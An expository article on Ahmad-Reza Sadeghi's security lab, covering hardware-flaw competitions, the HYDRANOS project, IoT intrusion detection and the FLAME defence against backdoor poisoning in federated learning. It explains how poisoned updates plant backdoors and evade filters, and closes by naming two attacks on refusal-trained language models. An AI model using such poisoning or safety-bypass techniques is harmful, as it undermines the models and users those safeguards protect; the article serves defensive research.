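Sadeghi received the 2018 Outstanding Contributions Award, which came with 1,000 US dollars, from SIGSAC, the security group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ATHENE's *ACM SIGSAC Outstanding Contributions Award 2018 goes to Prof. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi* (2018) gives only the general criteria, which include research, educating students and running conferences. Asokan won SIGSAC's Outstanding Innovation Award the same year, according to ICRI-CARS's *News & Events*.

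Intel, which had funded Sadeghi's institutes since 2012, gave him its Academic Leadership Award in 2021. The university's announcement of his next grant, *CROSSING-PI Prof. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi awarded ERC Advanced Grant* (Sadeghi, 2022), describes this award, the SIGSAC award and the Beckurts Prize as recognition of his influential research on computer security, particularly hardware-based security.

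### Hacking a chip on purpose

TrustLite and hardware shadow stacks both depend on the chip working as designed. Since 2018, Sadeghi's lab and Intel have run a competition, HACK@Event, in which teams look for security flaws in a chip's design. Intel, TU Darmstadt and Texas A&M University developed an open-source chip design for the competition and filled it with vulnerabilities. According to TU Darmstadt's *Hack@Events 2023*, these range from data corruption to leaks that compromise the entire system. In 2023, the competition took place at three conferences, on chip design, computer security and cryptographic hardware.

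The organisers of the 2023 and 2024 contests at DAC, the chip design conference, planted flaws in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip from Google. Synopsys, a chip-design software company, helped to organise both contests. By April 2025 the competition was called HackTheSilicon, and a team from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences won that month's final, according to TU Darmstadt's *HackTheSilicon @ DATE’25 Award Winners Announced!* (2025).

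The organisers call it the world's largest competition of its kind. *Sustainable security for computing systems*, the applicants' project description in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, cites the competition as evidence that ordinary software can exploit many kinds of hardware flaws.

### HYDRANOS

Sadeghi won a European Research Council Advanced Grant for his HYDRANOS project in April 2022. The grant is worth about 2.5 million euros over five years. The council funded 253 of the 1,735 applications in that round, or about 15 per cent.

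The project concerns attacks in which software exploits a flaw in the hardware it runs on. Spectre, one of the best known, takes advantage of how processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a malicious program can use them to work out secret data.

A manufacturer can patch faulty software but can change little in a chip after it leaves the factory. Sadeghi proposes making the parts of a chip that matter most for security reconfigurable and leaving the rest fixed. The manufacturer could then change the defences in the hardware when someone discovers a new attack.

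Reconfigurable parts take up space, use energy and reduce speed, so the designers have to choose which ones are worth including. They also need a safe way to change the configuration, since an attacker who could change it might switch off the defence. The project team plans to build a prototype and publish it as an open European computing platform.

HYDRANOS has four goals: to analyse these attacks, to find flaws before manufacture, to build the reconfigurable parts, and to give users a single interface for adjusting them. By February 2025, halfway through the grant, the project had worked on the first two, according to CORDIS's *Hardware-assisted Adaptive Cross-Layer Security for Computing Systems*. It had also supplied practical examples for more than 20 entries in a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses run by MITRE, a US non-profit.

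CORDIS lists seven publications from the project, all dated 2023 or 2024 and all about finding flaws in chip designs. Jeyavijayan Rajendran of Texas A&M co-authored all of them. Their main method is fuzzing, which runs a design on large numbers of generated test programs and looks for faulty behaviour. Fuzzing can handle larger designs than mathematical verification can, but it often fails to reach rarely used parts of the chip. HyPFuzz (2023) combines the two methods. MABFuzz and PSOFuzz use optimisation algorithms to guide the search, and one of the other tools uses machine learning.

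WhisperFuzz (2024) detects operations whose duration depends on secret data and locates the cause in the chip's design, so that engineers know what to fix. If a chip takes slightly longer to process some keys than others, an attacker can learn about the key by timing the chip. Another of the tools looks for leaks of the kind Spectre exploits.

The Darmstadt and Texas groups were still working on fuzzing in 2026, when Chen, Muttathil and colleagues covered hybrid methods in *Focus Session*. None of the seven listed publications presents the reconfigurable hardware that Sadeghi proposed in 2022. The five-year project began in September 2022 and runs until August 2027.

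## How the lab came to work on machine-learning security

Sadeghi's work on machine learning began in Bochum as a problem in cryptography. In 2008 and 2009 he and Thomas Schneider, a colleague at the Horst Görtz Institute, looked for ways to run a classifier on data that the classifier's operator could not see.

In *Generalized Universal Circuits for Secure Evaluation of Private Functions*, Sadeghi and Schneider considered two parties who compute a function that only one of them knows, on data that both keep private. They applied this to data classification. For example, a company could classify a hospital's test results without seeing them or revealing to the hospital how the classifier works.

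A year later, in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition*, Sadeghi, Schneider and Wehrenberg considered a client who wants to know whether a face is in a server's database. The server must not learn whose face it is or whether there was a match, and the client must learn nothing else about the database. They used Eigenfaces, an established algorithm that reduces each picture to a short list of numbers and looks for the closest list.

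1. The client encrypts the picture homomorphically, so that multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. The server can then reduce the picture to its short list without decrypting it.
2. The server computes the encrypted distance to every face in the database, with a little help from the client.
3. The two sides find the smallest distance with a garbled circuit, a calculation that the server encrypts gate by gate so that the client can carry it out without seeing the values in between.

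The third step was the main improvement. An earlier protocol used homomorphic encryption for the comparisons too, and for 1,000 faces it needed 61 messages to find the smallest distance. With the garbled circuit, the number of messages no longer grows with the database. Two ordinary PCs searched 1,000 faces in under 13 seconds. The protocol assumes that both sides follow its rules, though they may try to learn more than they should.

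This work protects the data that people feed into a finished classifier. It does not address attackers who interfere with the training, a problem Sadeghi's lab came to separately, through household devices.

### Recognising devices and detecting infected ones

Many internet-connected cameras, plugs and kettles have security flaws that their makers fix slowly or never. In *IoT Sentinel*, Miettinen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016) therefore proposed that the home router should recognise such devices and restrict them. N. Asokan co-authored this work and its successor.

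The router monitors a new device while its owner sets it up and records 23 features of each data packet, such as its size and protocol. It doesn't use the packet's contents, so it also works with encrypted traffic. A separate classifier for each known device type checks whether the new device matches. If the matching type has known vulnerabilities, the router lets the device reach only a few addresses, such as its maker's cloud service, and keeps it away from the trusted devices in the home.

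IoT Sentinel correctly identified 81.5 per cent of devices across 27 types. The rate was above 95 per cent for 17 types and about 50 per cent for the other ten. The system mostly confused near-identical products from the same maker, such as a D-Link siren and a D-Link water sensor with the same hardware and firmware. Miettinen and colleagues argued that these errors did little harm because such devices probably share vulnerabilities.

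IoT Sentinel relies on someone having reported a vulnerability. Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018; conference version 2019) designed *DÏoT* to detect attacks that nobody had seen before. It learns the normal traffic of each device type, treating packets rather like words in a sentence. A neural network estimates the probability of each packet from the 20 before it. A packet with a probability below 1 per cent counts as abnormal, and the router raises an alarm if more than half of 250 consecutive packets are abnormal.

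A smart plug sends so little traffic that one home would need about a day to collect enough for a reliable model. With federated learning, ten homes training together need about two and a half hours each. The homes share only their trained models, because the traffic itself could reveal the residents' habits.

The researchers infected five devices with Mirai, malware that takes over household devices and uses them to attack other computers. DÏoT detected 95.6 per cent of the attack traffic when its model was trained centrally. With federated learning, the rate fell from 95.4 per cent with five participants to 94.1 per cent with 15, a small loss in exchange for the privacy. DÏoT detected only a third of the traffic from infected devices that were waiting for orders. It raised no false alarms in a week-long test with 14 devices in real homes.

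DÏoT's designers assumed that new devices would behave normally for long enough to train the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020), Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues at the lab showed that if this assumption fails, an attacker who controls only household devices, not the routers, can make such a detector accept malware traffic as normal. In one test, the attack succeeded every time when a fifth of the homes had compromised devices.

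### FLAME

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data or updates. The 2020 attack planted a backdoor, behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a model might read road signs normally but mistake certain 30 km/h signs for 80 km/h ones. Checking the model's general accuracy would not expose this.

In federated learning, the server cannot inspect the training data. It receives only each participant's update, a long list of numbers for changing the shared model. Like an arrow, an update has a direction and a length. An attacker can send an update that points in an unusual direction, one so long that it dominates the average, or one that closely resembles honest participants' updates.

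Some earlier defences tried to pick out the malicious updates, which worked only when the attack matched the designers' assumptions. Others added enough random noise to remove the backdoor, but that much noise also damaged the model. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches. The co-authors included Schneider, who by then had his own group in Darmstadt, and Farinaz Koushanfar of the University of California San Diego. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the first version as FLGUARD, without Koushanfar as an author. *FLAME* appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2022.

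In each round of training, the server takes four steps:

1. **Filter:** it compares the directions of all the updates, keeps a group of similar ones that contains more than half of them, and discards the rest.
2. **Shorten:** it finds the median length of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and cuts any longer update down to that length.
3. **Average:** it averages the remaining updates with equal weight. DÏoT had given more weight to participants with more data, but a malicious participant can lie about that.
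4. **Add noise:** it adds a small random amount to every number in the model, in proportion to the median length.

Suppose five updates have lengths 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0, and the filter has missed the last one, which is malicious. The median is 1.1, so the first three stay as they are. The server shortens the other two to 1.1, multiplying the fourth by about 0.92 (1.1/1.2) and the fifth by about 0.18 (1.1/6.0). The malicious update's share of the total length falls from 59 per cent (6.0 of 10.2) to 21 per cent (1.1 of 5.2).

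The attacker cannot push up the median. If the server used the mean, which is 2.04 here, the attacker could raise the limit by sending a longer update. The median stays at 1.1 even if the malicious update has length 600. But shortening an update does not change its direction, so a weakened backdoor can survive the first three steps, and the noise is meant to remove it.

FLAME's filter also improves on an older method that sorted updates into two groups and discarded the smaller. An attacker could defeat that method by sending random decoy updates, which formed the small group and left the backdoored updates in the large one with the honest updates. FLAME's filter has no fixed number of groups and discards everything outside the majority.

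Nguyen and colleagues tested how much filtering and shortening reduce the noise needed to remove a backdoor, using household device traffic with 40 malicious participants out of 100. Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level of 0.10, which cut the model's accuracy on normal traffic to 54.2 per cent. After filtering and shortening, a level of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. They also gave a mathematical argument for how much noise is enough, but it covers only linear models, so they relied on experiments for neural networks.

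The main experiments used Reddit posts for next-word prediction, the 60,000 small images in CIFAR-10, and traffic from household devices. In the constrain-and-scale attack, the attacker trains the malicious model to stay close to the honest ones. The distributed attack splits the backdoor's trigger among several participants, and the edge-case attack targets unusual inputs. Projected gradient descent limits how far the malicious model can move from the shared one.

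| Attack | Data | Backdoor success without FLAME (%) | With FLAME (%) | Accuracy without FLAME (%) | With FLAME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100 | 0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| Constrain-and-scale | Device traffic | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Distributed | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
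| Projected gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |

Accuracy on Reddit is low even without an attack, because guessing someone's next word is hard. FLAME removed nearly all of the backdoors. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that accuracy fell by less than 0.4 per cent in all experiments. That holds for the constrain-and-scale attack, but they also reported losses of 5.0 percentage points for the edge-case attack and 3.7 for projected gradient descent.

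FLAME also works only if most participants are honest. If more than half are malicious, its filter keeps their updates and discards the honest ones.

The filter can still fail below that limit. In one test, 80 of 200 participants were malicious, and each used a different share of poisoned data so that their updates blended in with the honest ones. The filter caught none of them. The backdoor worked every time when the filter was the only defense, but never worked when shortening and noise were added.

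That test is relevant to a challenge from outside the lab. In 2022 Jing Xu and colleagues reported that their attack on federated graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected items, could bypass FLAME. Nguyen and colleagues replied that Xu's group had implemented only the filter, without the shortening and noise. Nguyen's group says that Xu's group agreed and corrected its paper. The exchange confirms that the filter is not enough by itself, but it is not a test of the complete defence. In 2024 Sadeghi and three colleagues published LayerDBA, an attack against defences that compare updates by similarity, as FLAME's filter does.

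One version of FLAME also hides the updates from the server, because an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Each participant splits every number in its update into two parts that add up to it, for example 7 into 12 and −5, and sends each part to a different server. As long as the servers do not collude, they can run FLAME together without either having access to the original numbers. The researchers built this second layer of protection with ABY, a framework for joint computation on private data that Schneider had helped to develop, and so returned to the interest in cryptography from the Bochum years.

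### The Private AI institute

Intel's university research office founded the Private AI Collaborative Research Institute and then invited Borsetta and the antivirus company Avast to join, according to Gen Digital (2020), now Avast's parent company. The institute funds research on privacy and trust in decentralised AI, where the data and training stay spread across many machines. After an open call for proposals in 2020, it chose nine projects at eight universities, including Carnegie Mellon, Toronto and the National University of Singapore.

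TU Darmstadt's *Successful due to expertise in trustworthy artificial intelligence* reported in December 2020 that Sadeghi's and Schneider's groups had both been selected for the Private AI institute. Sadeghi took part as the head of a member group, and the announcements do not name him as director, the post he had held at both earlier Intel institutes. Black Hat's 2024 biography lists Private AI among the centres that grew out of his cooperation with Intel, but it does not call him its director either. FLAME's funders included the institute, Huawei's OpenS3 Lab and the German Research Foundation.

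### Later defences and synthetic media

After FLAME, the lab published several more defences for federated learning. DeepSight (2022) inspects the models for signs of a backdoor, BayBFed (2023) uses Bayesian statistics, and FreqFed (2024) analyses the updates as frequencies, the way an engineer analyses sound. In CrowdGuard (2024), the participants help detect backdoored models.

SafeSplit (2025) extended this work to split learning, in which each participant holds only the first layers of a neural network and the server holds the rest. This suits small devices that could not train a whole model. Participants usually train one after another, so the server has no simultaneous updates to compare and cannot use a filter like FLAME's directly. SafeSplit defends against participants who plant backdoors in this setting. According to TU Darmstadt, Sadeghi, Phillip Rieger and Alessandro Pegoraro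 taught a tutorial on the security of split learning at a summer school in Dubrovnik in 2025.

The lab also began working on ways to distinguish real material from synthetic. DEMASQ (2024) detects text written by ChatGPT. VoiceRadar (2025) detects voice deepfakes, artificial recordings that imitate a real person, by analysing very small variations in frequency. SafeSplit and VoiceRadar both appeared at the 2025 NDSS conference, where the lab won two distinguished paper awards. The awards were probably for these two papers, since dblp lists no others by Sadeghi at that conference.

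Sadeghi spoke about the same problem in 2025 at ICISSP, a conference on information security and privacy. His talk, "Turing's Echo on Deceptive Machines", was named after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test a machine by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. The subtitle describes distinguishing human from AI creations as a challenge, which his lab was working on by building detectors for text and speech.

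"AI Utopia or Dystopia", a 2020 conference paper Sadeghi wrote with four co-authors, is about securing AI hardware. In 2022, he edited the report of a seminar on whether AI for cybersecurity was "a Blessing or a Curse" with Nele Mentens and Stjepan Picek.

He has taken firmer positions in technical papers, always with co-authors. In the 2009 face recognition paper, Sadeghi and his colleagues warned that biometric systems could let others profile and track people against their will. In the FLAME paper, he and his co-authors held that no server can be sure of detecting every backdoored model, because the attacker controls both the direction and the length of an update. FLAME therefore adds noise even after it has filtered the updates.

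### Machine learning for testing chips

Hardware remained a large part of the lab's work throughout these years, and HYDRANOS began the same year FLAME appeared at USENIX Security. CURE (2021) is a processor design whose enclaves, or protected compartments, can be adapted to different kinds of software. In GhostTouch (2022), Sadeghi and colleagues from several groups attacked touchscreens without physical contact. A 2023 paper described how to defeat protections in ARM's TrustZone-M, a security feature for small chips, by briefly disturbing the chip while it runs.

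Some projects combined the two fields. FLAIRS (2023) uses reconfigurable chips to speed up secure federated learning. A 2024 paper applies a graph neural network to C-FLAT's task of attesting a program's execution path.

Machine learning also changed how the lab looks for flaws in processors. A fuzzer can use a trained generator that learns which sequences of instructions are worth trying, instead of relying on random test programs. Sadeghi, Rajendran and others presented such a fuzzer in 2024. In 2025 Lichao Wu, a postdoctoral researcher in the lab, presented HFL, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

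Wu's list of publications continues into 2026. It includes GoldenFuzz, which generates tests for hardware, and Fuzzilicon, which tests finished processors instead of designs. It also includes two attacks on large language models: NeuroStrike, which targets individual neurons in models trained to refuse harmful requests, and GateBreaker, which targets models that send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. The list gives no co-authors, so it is better evidence of the lab's direction than of Sadeghi's share in the work.
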